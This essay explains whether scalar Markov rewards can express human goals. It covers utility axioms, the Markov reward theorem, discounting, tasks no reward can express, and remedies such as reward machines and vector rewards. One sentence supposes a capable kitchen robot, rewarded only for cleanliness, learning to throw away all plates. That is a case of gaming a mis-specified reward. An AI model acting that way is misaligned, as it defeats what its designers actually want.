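**Continuity** requires a break-even point. Suppose someone prefers a concert ticket to a cinema ticket, and a cinema ticket to nothing. Then there must be some chance of getting the concert ticket, perhaps 60%, and otherwise nothing, that she would accept as an even trade for the cinema ticket. This seems harmless for tickets, but it also rules out the view that no chance of a car crash, however small, is worth taking to reach a destination.

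If a person's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function u that gives every lottery a number, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher number. The utility of a lottery is the average utility of what it contains:

$$u(pA + (1-p)B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B).$$

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by such an average obeys the four axioms. Only the zero point and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

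According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), one advantage of this approach is that it separates the reward from the mechanics of the environment. A passenger who knows nothing about brakes or ice can still say how much crash risk she would accept.

### Turning choices into numbers

The proof of the utility theorem also gives a method for finding the utilities. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate it by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then using break-even points to assign utilities to everything else. In the driving example, arriving has a utility of 1 and crashing has a utility of 0. Suppose a person is indifferent between staying parked and setting off with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash. The drive has an expected utility of 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 0 = 0.9999, so staying parked must also have a utility of 0.9999.

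On the scale from the earlier driving example, arriving is worth 10 and staying parked is worth 0. If c is the value of a crash, the same indifference means that

$$0.9999 \times 10 + 0.0001 \times c = 0,$$

so c = −9.999 / 0.0001 = −99,990. The two scales represent the same preferences, since multiplying the first by 100,000 and subtracting 99,990 gives the second. If there is no discounting and every other step earns 0, the designer can simply attach 10 to the step on which the car arrives and −99,990 to the step on which it crashes. For this person, the original penalty of −50 was too small by a factor of about 2,000.

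Scoring each additional outcome requires one more break-even point. Suppose the same person is indifferent between arriving late for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of staying parked. Arriving late is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

These answers also determine the highest crash risk she should accept when the best she can hope for is a late arrival. She is indifferent about setting off when the risk p satisfies 7(1 − p) − 99,990p = 0, which gives about 1 in 14,285. If she says she would accept no more than 1 in 50,000, no utility function fits all three answers, so either she has made a mistake or her preferences break at least one of the axioms.

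### Why a utility isn't yet a reward

With a utility for every history, it is easy to produce something that looks like a reward. Write h for the history so far, t for the next step and h·t for the history with that step added. Then define the reward as the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

If the empty history has a utility of 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, because the utilities of the intermediate histories cancel. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if rewards can be defined this way. The problem is that the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it.

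Suppose a woman asks a kitchen robot for variety. Lunch and dinner can each be pasta or rice, and a day is worth 1 if the two meals differ and 0 if they are the same. Her preferences obey all four axioms, but no single reward for pasta at dinner can represent them, because pasta should earn 1 after a lunch of rice and 0 after a lunch of pasta. Here the robot only has to remember lunch, but in general the reward may require a perfect memory of the entire history, which a real agent or observer may not have.

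The number of utilities to specify also grows exponentially with the length of the history. With 100 possible steps, there are 10²⁰ histories of length ten, and the four axioms allow each one to have an unrelated utility. A reward function needs only one number for each possible step, and a discount that varies by step needs another for each, so 200 numbers would cover histories of any length. Only highly structured preferences can fit into so few numbers, and the fifth axiom describes that structure.

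### The fifth axiom

The new axiom is called temporal γ-indifference. It assigns each step t a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, and requires that taking t first multiplies the difference in value between any two lotteries by γ(t). The notation t·A means taking step t and then facing lottery A. If A is better than B by 10 units and γ(t) is 0.9, then t·A must be better than t·B by 9 units.

An axiom about preferences can't refer to units of value, so Bowling and colleagues express the differences through gambles. Suppose A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D. Then

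$$u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D),$$

which is the same as u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Halving both sides turns them into expected utilities. The person is therefore indifferent between a fair coin toss for A or D and a fair coin toss for B or C. A weighted coin can show in the same way that one difference is a certain fraction of another. For a step t, the coin must land heads with probability q = 1/(1 + γ(t)). The axiom then takes the following form, in which ∼ means that the person is indifferent:

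$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A.$$

When γ(t) = 1, the coin is fair. Let t be an hour in a waiting room, A a concert and B a dental appointment. The first coin toss gives either the wait followed by the concert, or the appointment without a wait. The second gives either the wait followed by the appointment, or the concert without a wait. Both tosses give the person the same chance of each event and the same chance of waiting, and the axiom requires her not to care which event the wait delays.

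The reward now follows in a few lines. Because the person is indifferent, the two sides have the same expected utility. Since (1 − q)/q equals γ(t), dividing both by q and rearranging gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Collecting the terms for A on one side and those for B on the other shows that the difference

$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$$

has the same value when B takes the place of A. This holds for every A and every B, so the difference doesn't depend on what follows the step. It is a constant that belongs to t alone. Call it r(t). For any history h that follows t,

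$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h).$$

If nothing follows, u(h) is 0 and r(t) is just the utility of taking the step and stopping. Applying the formula to each step in turn gives, for three steps,

$$u(t_1 \cdot t_2 \cdot t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3).$$

This is a discounted return whose discount can differ from step to step. The converse also holds, since ranking lotteries by an expected return of this kind obeys all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues call the result the Markov reward theorem.

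For example, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 0, and t is a wait with γ(t) = 0.9. If waiting and then getting A is worth 8, then r(t) = 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1, so waiting and then getting B must be worth −1. The wait shrinks the difference in value between A and B from 10 to 9, as the axiom requires.

The theorem determines the reward up to multiplication by a positive number, so potential shaping is no longer allowed. Shaping left the ranking of policies unchanged in the grid, but the preferences here also cover runs that stop halfway, and a shaping bonus changes the value of those runs.

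### What the axiom forbids

Under the axiom, a step can make everything after it matter less, but it can't change which continuation the person prefers. The woman who wants variety violates this axiom. She prefers rice after pasta and pasta after rice, but the axiom requires her to prefer the same dish in both cases, the one she would choose if she were having only a single plate.

The axiom also rules out an attitude to risk that changes along the way. Suppose a passenger who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash has a near miss, and from then on would accept only 1 in 100,000. Under the formula, a near miss with reward r and discount γ changes the values of arriving, staying parked and crashing from 10, 0 and −99,990 to r + 10γ, r and r − 99,990γ. For any r and any nonzero γ, the break-even risk is still 1 in 10,000. A Markov reward can represent her new caution only if later observations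 include some record of the near miss.

A step also cannot make later steps matter more, because its discount, γ(t), may not exceed 1. For example, a quiz card that doubles the value of every later question would need a discount of 2. A designer can get around this by showing the current multiplier on the screen, so that a correct answer under "double points" is a different step from a correct answer under "single points" and can have its own reward.

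### Where the discount comes from

Engineers often choose one constant discount factor for convenience, such as the 0.999 in the Gigaflow driving simulator. In the theorem, the preferences instead determine the discount factor γ(t) for each step, just as they determine the reward.

This idea comes from an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which added three axioms to the four about gambles. A person must be indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour, her plans before a step must agree with her preferences after it, and the distant future must eventually stop mattering. These axioms lead to the same kind of formula, with a reward and a discount for each combination of state and action.

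Pitis also shows why one constant discount isn't always enough. A traveller walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. She can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100 to her, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes that change level have values of their own. These values aren't irrational, but if the discount is fixed at 0.9 and the rewards fit her best routes, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses her preference between the two. The same reversal occurs for every constant discount below 1.

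A constant discount can still produce the right behaviour. Pitis proves that, for any constant below 1, exactly one reward function correctly values both the best policy and any single departure from it. That function may still rank worse policies in the wrong order. Its formula uses the value of acting optimally from each state, so a designer would have to solve the problem before writing down the reward.

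Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced Pitis's three extra axioms with one, memorylessness, which requires that the past not affect how a person ranks lotteries over the future. To get an undiscounted sum of rewards, they needed a stronger axiom, additivity. It implies that a person can improve each part of a run separately and ignore the parts already settled. Temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may exceed 1, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1.

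| Result | What the person ranks | Added to the four axioms | Value of a step and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Lotteries over pairs of a state and a policy | Three axioms, and the assumption that history doesn't matter | Reward plus discounted future; the discount may exceed 1 for a while |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over trajectories | Memorylessness | Reward plus the future times any positive number |
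| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over trajectories | Additivity | Reward plus the future |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward plus the future times a number from 0 to 1 |

Researchers still build on the earliest of these results, Pitis's theorem. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) uses the theorem's reward and variable discount to justify agents that choose partly at random.

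The four axioms about gambles don't imply that a person's rewards can be added up over time. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, shows that this assumption conflicts with the axioms in repeated bets for money. A person who has just won 100 dollars may care less about winning another 100, so two wins together are worth less to her than twice one win. A reward can capture this if it depends on her current wealth as well as the latest bet, but not if it depends on the latest bet alone.

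A variable discount lets one theorem cover several kinds of task. If γ(t) is 0, nothing after step t matters, so that step can mark the end of a game. If γ(t) is always 1, rewards add up and the total may grow forever. To compare policies in runs that never end, Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good.

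This rule doesn't compare every pair of policies. Suppose one policy has running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and another has 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The higher total alternates between them forever, so the rule ranks neither policy above the other, and it doesn't rank them as equal either. A person's ranking of policies can therefore be incomplete even if her ranking of finite histories is complete. Abel and Ho describe the rule as a natural choice, but not the only one.

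### When the designer holds the preferences

In the basic version of the theorem, the preferences are about what the agent observes and does. Bowling and colleagues call these subjective goals, and the agent can work out its own reward from its latest experience. More often, a designer builds an agent to do something the designer wants. The researchers call the designer's goals objective goals, meaning only that they belong to somebody outside the agent.

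The designer may observe more than the agent does. A robot vacuum cleaner detects dust and collisions, while its owner also sees that it frightens the cat. The robot can't compute a penalty for this from its own sensors, but the owner can send it one. The theorem still holds with her observations in place of the robot's. If her preferences over lotteries of her own histories obey the five axioms, they can be written as a reward that depends only on what she currently observes.

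In this version, the designer also discounts the rewards, and the agent just adds up the numbers it receives. If every step has a discount of 0.9, the agent receives 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 for a reward of 10 on the third step.

Letting the designer observe more can also repair some violations of the fifth axiom. If the woman who wants variety keeps a note of what she had for lunch, her latest observation at dinner includes the lunch, and the reward can depend on that observation alone. The robot needs to see the note as well, or it will receive different rewards for what looks to it like the same dinner. Pitis gives a general form of this repair, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same situation and leave the person with the same preferences about what to do next. This always works in theory, but the number of such states may be infinite even when the original environment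 has only a few.

Even the designer's version defines goals in terms of observations, and people often care about things they don't observe. If the vacuum cleaner pushes the dust under a rug and the owner never looks there, her history of observations is the same as it would be with a clean floor, so both outcomes have the same value under the theorem. She may well prefer the clean floor, but that preference isn't about her observations, so it doesn't count as a goal in the theorem's sense. This problem goes away if the designer observes the full state of the environment, a special case that Bowling and colleagues also discuss. Full observation is realistic for a chessboard or a simulator, but not for a living room.

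### Existence without a recipe

Given this definition of a goal, a scalar reward can therefore express preferences that obey the five axioms, so the claim's first premise holds for them. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* describes natural tasks that no scalar Markov reward can express. This is consistent with the theorem, because those tasks must break at least one of its conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax.

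Whether a reward can express a goal depends on how the goal is defined. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is for the agent to follow a particular policy, a suitable reward always exists, such as +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what the agent should do in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is more useful because a person can have preferences about outcomes without knowing how to achieve them.

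Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount, γ, for preferences that obey the axioms. It considers each possible step taken once and taken twice, sorts these short histories from worst to best, and finds each one's break-even point by repeatedly narrowing down a probability. The discount comes from comparing a step taken once with the same step taken twice. If taking it once is worth 10 and taking it twice is worth 19, the second 10 counted for 9, so γ is 0.9.

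The algorithm is called efficient because its running time is modest compared with the number of possible steps. A robot with 20 possible sensor readings and 5 actions has 100 possible steps, which makes 200 short histories. Finding each break-even point to within 0.0001 takes about 14 yes-or-no questions, or about 2,800 in all, plus the questions needed for sorting. Answering them would be tedious but possible. But a robot with a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white camera can receive 2¹⁰⁰ different images, about 10³⁰, and nobody could answer questions about all of them.

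The questions would also be strange. A designer would have to say whether seeing a certain image and turning left is better than a 30% chance of the best short history and a 70% chance of the worst. Pitis's own framework has a similar problem. People compare pairs, each consisting of a starting state and a policy, and he concedes that there is "no obvious way" to express such preferences in practice.

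Small probabilities are hard to elicit precisely, even when the question is clear. A search that is accurate to within 0.0001 can't reliably distinguish a break-even crash risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 5,000. The penalty would be −99,990 in the first case and −49,990 in the second. If a passenger is unsure which risk is their break-even point, the designer could choose either penalty, even though one is about half the other.

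The algorithm assumes that the person can answer every question consistently. In effect, it converts preferences that are already complete into a more convenient form, but doesn't supply any that the person has never worked out. Bowling and colleagues say explicitly that their result assumes all goals can be expressed rationally, and mathematics alone can't establish that this is true of people.

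### A different claim: "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hypothesis with a similar name, but it is about intelligence rather than the expression of goals. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, co-wrote the paper, and Bowling and colleagues carefully distinguish the two claims.

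A lecture from McGill University presents the paper as a thought experiment about whether pursuing reward could be a single problem behind all of artificial intelligence. Researchers usually study abilities such as perception and language separately, each with its own measure of success. Under the paper's hypothesis, an agent develops these abilities because they help it collect reward. In one of the lecture's examples, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need to recognise dirt, handle crockery and plan its work, though none of these skills is part of its reward.

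Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Every human goal might have a reward that captures it perfectly, even if training on rewards can't produce general intelligence. Or maximising some simple reward might produce great intelligence, even if many human goals have no matching reward. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023) disputes the hypothesis about intelligence, arguing that an intelligent agent must be able to weigh conflicting objectives and that maximising a single number doesn't handle this adequately.

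The kitchen robot could behave exactly as "Reward is enough" predicts and still have the wrong reward. A very capable robot rewarded only for cleanliness might learn that the surest way to avoid dirty plates is to throw them all away.

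## Preferences that a scalar reward cannot express

The woman who wants a different dish at lunch and dinner has an ordinary preference, but no Markov reward for the dishes can match it. Abel and colleagues investigated how often this problem arises in a thought experiment where a designer, Alice, writes a reward for her learning agent, Bob.

### Three kinds of task

Alice's task can be a list of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. With a ranking of trajectories, she can ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

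A reward expresses a list of acceptable policies if they all tie for the highest expected return and every other policy gets less. It expresses a ranking of policies if their expected returns put them in the same order.

Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task they study includes some that no Markov reward can express. For example, Alice might want a robot on a grid to pick one of the four directions and keep moving that way. A Markov reward here depends only on the robot's square and its move, so a step up from a given square earns the same whether the robot has been moving up all along or has just turned. As a result, no such reward can rank the four straight-line policies above all the others.

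Some failures are easier to dismiss, such as a reward's inability to express preferences about situations that never arise. Suppose Alice cares how a robot would behave in the cellar, but it never goes there. Two policies that differ only in the cellar produce identical trajectories, so they have the same return under any reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such wishes because they define goals as preferences about histories, and both policies produce the same history.

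Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, by drawing 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each measurement. In nearly every setting, some of the lists had no matching reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built examples. But the measurements don't show how often a real designer will meet one, because people don't choose tasks at random.

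An algorithm can find a matching reward, or report that none exists, if it is given a complete description of an environment with finitely many states. It treats the reward for each action in each state as an unknown and turns the task into linear equations and inequalities. Abel and colleagues tried this on a grid with a goal and a fire, where they accepted only two very cautious policies. An agent trained on the computed reward quickly learned one of them. Agents trained on the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire settled on slightly different behaviour. Alice has to know which policies she wants before she can use the algorithm.

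### Different actions in two states

The simplest task that a scalar reward cannot express has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. For example, a kitchen robot that cooks lunch and dinner every day, with a fixed dish for each meal, might have to serve pasta at one and rice at the other. V₁₂ denotes the expected return of serving pasta (dish 1) at lunch and rice (dish 2) at dinner.

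A Markov reward can depend on the meal and on the dish. Dinner follows lunch whatever the robot serves, so the return splits into a part from lunches, x, and a part from dinners, y:

$$V_{11} = x_1 + y_1, \quad V_{12} = x_1 + y_2, \quad V_{21} = x_2 + y_1, \quad V_{22} = x_2 + y_2.$$

Adding the two wanted policies together, and then the two unwanted ones, gives the same sum:

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = x_1 + x_2 + y_1 + y_2 = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

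If both wanted policies had higher returns than both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no reward can produce that ordering. Discounting changes the sizes of x and y but not the argument.

If Alice chooses rewards that make the two policies she wants tie for best with a return of 10 each, the returns of the two she doesn't want must also add up to 20. Neither can exceed 10, so each must equal 10, and serving pasta twice a day earns the robot as much as doing what Alice wants.

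A scalar reward can only partly capture even a weaker preference. Suppose Alice objects only to rice twice a day and is indifferent among the other three menus. A reward of 1 for pasta and 0 for rice ranks the unwanted menu last, but it also makes the robot serve pasta at every meal. Alice can't fix this by giving the three acceptable menus equal value, because V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ − V₁₁ means the unwanted menu would have that value too.

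### A limit on the chance of a collision

Suppose a designer tells a delivery car to go as fast as possible with at most a 1% chance of a collision. Route S has no risk and a payoff of 0. Route R is faster and has a payoff of 10, but its risk is 2%. R breaks the limit, so the designer prefers S.

The car can also toss a coin to choose between the routes. This gives a 1% risk, which is within the limit, and an average payoff of 5, which is higher than S's. The designer therefore prefers the coin toss to S.

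Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom. If S is better than R, then a guaranteed S should be better than a 50% chance of each, but here it is worse.

An obvious way to turn the limit into a reward is to subtract a penalty for each collision. The expected returns for three different penalties are:

| Penalty per collision | Route S | Coin toss | Route R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
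| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Below 500, the car always takes R and breaks the limit. Above 500, it always takes S and gives up speed that the designer would have allowed. At exactly 500, S, R and every mixture of them have the same expected reward, so maximizing reward need not produce the mixture the designer wants.

Giving the car a memory wouldn't help. A reward scores what happens on a trip, and each trip either ends in a collision or doesn't, so the 1% isn't a fact about any one trip. Under any reward, even one that depends on the whole history, the value of the coin toss is exactly halfway between the values of S and R, so it can never be higher than both.

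The limit also violates continuity. The designer prefers the coin toss to S, and S to R, so continuity requires some lottery between the coin toss and R to be exactly as good as S. But the coin toss already uses up the whole 1%. Any extra chance of R exceeds the limit and makes the lottery worse than S, so no such lottery exists. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can violate both axioms.

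### Attitudes to risk

Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $2 million, although the gamble pays $1 million on average. Skalse and Abate (2024) use this example to introduce risk aversion in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The second million is worth less to a person than the first, as is also the case in repeated bets for money.

Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't, in general, build this caution into the reward. If two Markov rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all trajectories in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A designer who keeps the ranking can therefore change only the unit and zero point of the scale, and can't make later gains count for less when earlier ones were large.

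Environments in which only one path leads to each state are an exception. The state then shows everything that happened before, so the reward can depend on that history. But the designer would need a detailed map of the environment, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in other environments.

Bowling and colleagues consider another kind of caution, in which the designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to take another 0 or 1. Suppose the odds are even and the penalty is three times the variance. An agent that always takes 1 ends with 1 or 2, so its average is 1.5, its variance is 0.25, and its score is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. An agent that always takes the opposite of what it received ends with exactly 1 every time and scores 1, but it has to remember the first number. No Markov reward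 can make remembering it necessary unless the state includes that number.

### Several objectives

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective, and the designer supplies a rule for combining them. Suppose a parent is choosing a tutoring program and judges each program by its average score in its weaker subject:

| Program | Maths | Reading | Weaker subject |
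|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading only | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The parent ranks the balanced program first and the other two tied for last. No weighted average of the scores gives this ranking. With equal weights, the one-sided programs get 5 each and the balanced program gets 4, and with unequal weights one of the one-sided programs scores even higher.

Skalse and Abate prove that checking weighted sums is enough. If any scalar Markov reward ranks all policies as the designer's rule does, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does so too. They use this result to show that four natural rules have no matching scalar reward, except in degenerate cases:

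- put one objective strictly before another
- judge by the worst score
- count how many targets the policy meets
- maximise one objective while keeping another above a minimum.

Strict priority is the least worrying of the four in practice. If the agent can choose from only a finite number of policies, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking as putting safety strictly first. The rankings differ when the agent can also choose among policies at random, because it can then make the loss of safety so small that a gain in speed outweighs it.

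In the tutoring example, a coin toss between the two one-sided programs averages 5 in each subject. The parent's rule therefore ranks the coin toss above the balanced program, even though each child would learn only one subject. A parent who cares about one particular child would instead judge by that child's weaker subject and reject the coin toss. The tutor then needs to remember what it has taught, because another maths lesson is valuable only if maths is the weaker subject so far.

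All these results are about ranking policies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal, but they require the reward to express the full ranking because agents often don't find the best policy.

### Tasks about what could have happened

Skalse and Abate also identify tasks they call modal, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does.

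Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner starts at its charger in a house with a sunken living room. If there is a ramp, the robot can clean the room and return. If there is only a step, it will drop into the room and get stuck. A penalty for entering the room is therefore right only when there is no ramp.

For any one environment, there is an ordinary reward that ranks policies as the modal instruction does. But if the instruction makes real use of possibility, no single ordinary reward works in every environment. The designer would have to list the inescapable states of each house, which defeats much of the purpose of a robot that learns its own way around. Abel and colleagues prove a related result for tasks defined by lists of acceptable policies. Such a task may have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

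Instructions like this are useful when a designer doesn't fully trust the training environment. If a simulator underestimates the danger, an agent that learned in it to stay away from places where an accident could easily happen still has some margin of safety, while one that learned only to avoid accidents may have none.

### What the remedies cost

Whether memory helps depends on which condition the preference breaks.

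| Preference | Condition it breaks | Does remembering the past help? |
|---|---|---|
| Different dishes at lunch and dinner | Fifth axiom | Yes, if the robot remembers lunch |
| Less value for each extra dollar | Fifth axiom | Yes, with a running total |
| At most a 1% chance of a collision | Independence and continuity | No |
| The weaker of two average scores | Independence | No |
| Always being able to return | None, in one known environment | No, the reward needs a map |

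**Adding history to the state** is the most direct fix. For the robot that should keep moving in one direction, the state needs to include only the last move. On a 10-by-10 grid, this raises the number of states from 100 to at most 500, because each position can be paired with one of four last moves or with none. Recording every move requires far more states, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of moves.

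**Reward machines** store only the information about past events that the task requires. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a type of finite state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Events in the environment move the machine from one state to another, and the reward depends on these moves. For the kitchen robot, lunch would put the machine into a "had pasta" or "had rice" state, and the machine would then give a reward of 1 if dinner was the other dish. The agent has access to the machine's structure, so it needs less experience to learn the task.

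Somebody still has to write the machine, and its fixed number of states limits its memory. It can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but it can't count without limit. If a robot must use two doors equally often over its whole life, the machine may need to track a difference between the two counts that grows too large for any fixed number of states to represent.

**Vector rewards** keep the objectives separate. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) solves the two-state task with two rewards and a minimum total for each. In the kitchen example, pasta would earn 0 on both rewards, and rice would earn 1 on the first and −1 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 per meal, the minimum totals are 2 and −8, so the discounted count of rice meals must be between 2 and 8. Rice at every meal gives 10 and no rice gives 0, so both fail. Rice only at lunch gives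 5.26 and rice only at dinner gives 4.74, so both wanted menus pass.

Miura proves that this method can separate any list of acceptable deterministic policies from any list of unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies. If two are acceptable, the designer might need as many as 1,022 rewards, although a single minimum often rules out many policies.

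The method also fails to exclude a robot that tosses a coin before every meal. This robot serves an average of 5 discounted units of rice, so it meets both minimums, but on half the days it serves the same dish twice. By Miura's condition, no number of extra rewards could exclude it, because its average totals equal those of an even mixture of the two wanted menus. Letting the robot remember what it served at lunch solves the problem.

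Learning a vector reward from people's judgements is harder too. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that neither of two trajectories is better overall. They prove that, with two or more objectives, any model that treats such answers sensibly makes the standard fitting problem non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck on a poor fit. Even a perfect fit usually gives a set of reasonable policies, not a single best one, and somebody must choose between them.

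**Tracking the return so far** is a simple way to handle many attitudes to risk. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add one number, the stock, to the state. Without discounting, the stock is a starting value the designer chooses plus all the rewards so far.

For example, suppose a courier needs to earn $100 today and has no use for more. The stock starts at −100, and the reward for each job is the amount by which it reduces the shortfall. The last job of the day offers a choice between a certain $40 and an even chance of $90 or nothing. If the courier has already earned $60, the certain job removes the whole $40 shortfall, while the gamble removes $20 on average. If the courier has earned only $10, the certain job removes $40 of the $90 shortfall, while the gamble removes $45 on average. The best choice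 depends on the stock, and an agent that can see it can learn to choose correctly with an ordinary reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to reach a range of scores in the video game Pong by changing only its starting stock.

This conversion to an ordinary reward works only if the designer wants to maximise the average of some utility of the total. With discounting, the utility must also meet a further condition. The conversion can't express the view that any loss is equally unacceptable. On that view, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a dollar is as bad as one that always loses everything, whereas an average would rate the first policy almost as highly as one that never loses. Ávila Pires and colleagues can still optimise this objective in undiscounted tasks of limited length by tracking the whole distribution of returns, but the agent is then no longer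 maximising an expected reward.

No single method covers all these cases and is also easy to use. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They found, for example, that reward machines can rank policies in ways that temporal logic (a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually") cannot, and vice versa. Some formalisms can express everything that certain others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these more expressive ones in general.

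### Is the preference at fault?

*Reward is enough* acknowledged that agents may have several objectives but held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors reply that weighted combinations rule out some trade-offs that people want, as in the tutoring example. They add that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so vector rewards are more general.

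They also have practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. An agent that does this can learn policies for many weightings at once and switch between them when its users' priorities change. It can also report which trade-off it made, so people can review the decision and adjust the weights. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system with separate scores for animal safety and production can detect that it has never had to trade one off against the other, and ask a person or shut down.

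Bowling and colleagues note that preferences expressible only with vector rewards always violate at least one of the rationality axioms. Miura likewise observes that lists of acceptable policies can violate the independence axiom. Scalar rewards can therefore express every goal if only rational goals count.

This answer is convincing for the variance penalty. The agent that always takes 1 ends with at least as much reward as the other agent in every case, and with more half the time. The variance penalty still ranks the other agent higher, even though it turns down extra reward to be predictable. A designer who saw this would probably conclude that the penalty poorly described what she wanted.

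This answer is less convincing for the kitchen robot. The fifth axiom allows a value to be split into a reward for each step, but someone who breaks it by wanting a change from pasta hasn't made a mistake. The answer also doesn't cover modal tasks, because an instruction to keep a way back open need not break any axiom in a given house.

The collision limit could apply to each trip or to the average across trips. Once the coin has landed on R, the car sets out on a trip with a 2% risk. If the designer would object at that point, she wanted a limit on every trip, and thinking about the axiom has helped her discover this. But if a regulator allows a fleet an average risk of 1% per trip, sending half the cars along R is exactly what she wants. Telling her that the regulator's rule violates independence won't change the rule or give her a reward that expresses it.

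The answer works for the theorem, because the theorem covers only preferences that obey the axioms. It supports the broader claim that a reward can capture everything a person wants only if people are willing to give up the preferences that violate the axioms.

The practical arguments of Vamplew and colleagues apply even to a designer whose preferences obey every axiom. She may not yet know how much weight each objective deserves, and scoring each objective separately lets her find out. But she still needs a rule for choosing among the policies, and if she settles on fixed weights, a scalar reward would have been enough.

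The designer with the regulated fleet can keep the 1% limit and use an algorithm built for constrained tasks, which receives the limit separately from the reward. Or she can choose a penalty for collisions and accept the resulting risk. If she sets the penalty at 400, every car will take the 2% route.

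## Whether human preferences meet the conditions

The regulator's 1% limit broke two of the axioms, but the claim's second premise is about ordinary people's preferences. Psychologists and economists have tested these against the axioms since the 1950s. People's preferences follow some axioms much more closely than others.

### Options that a person can't rank

Completeness fails when someone choosing between two options neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a preferential gap. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

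Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to tell a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. The twenty-dollar bonus for the job abroad was a rough version of this test. In Ruth Chang's example, a woman tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. She would prefer the taste of a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea to that of the first. If the coffee and the first tea were equally good, the fragrant tea would have to taste better than the coffee too. But she may well judge that it doesn't, in which case the coffee and the first tea weren't equally good.

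No scalar reward can represent her judgements. If the plain tea is worth 5 and the fragrant tea 5.1, any value below 5.1 for the coffee ranks the fragrant tea above it, and any value above 5 ranks the coffee above the plain tea. Every number is below 5.1, above 5, or both, so the reward always implies a preference she doesn't have.

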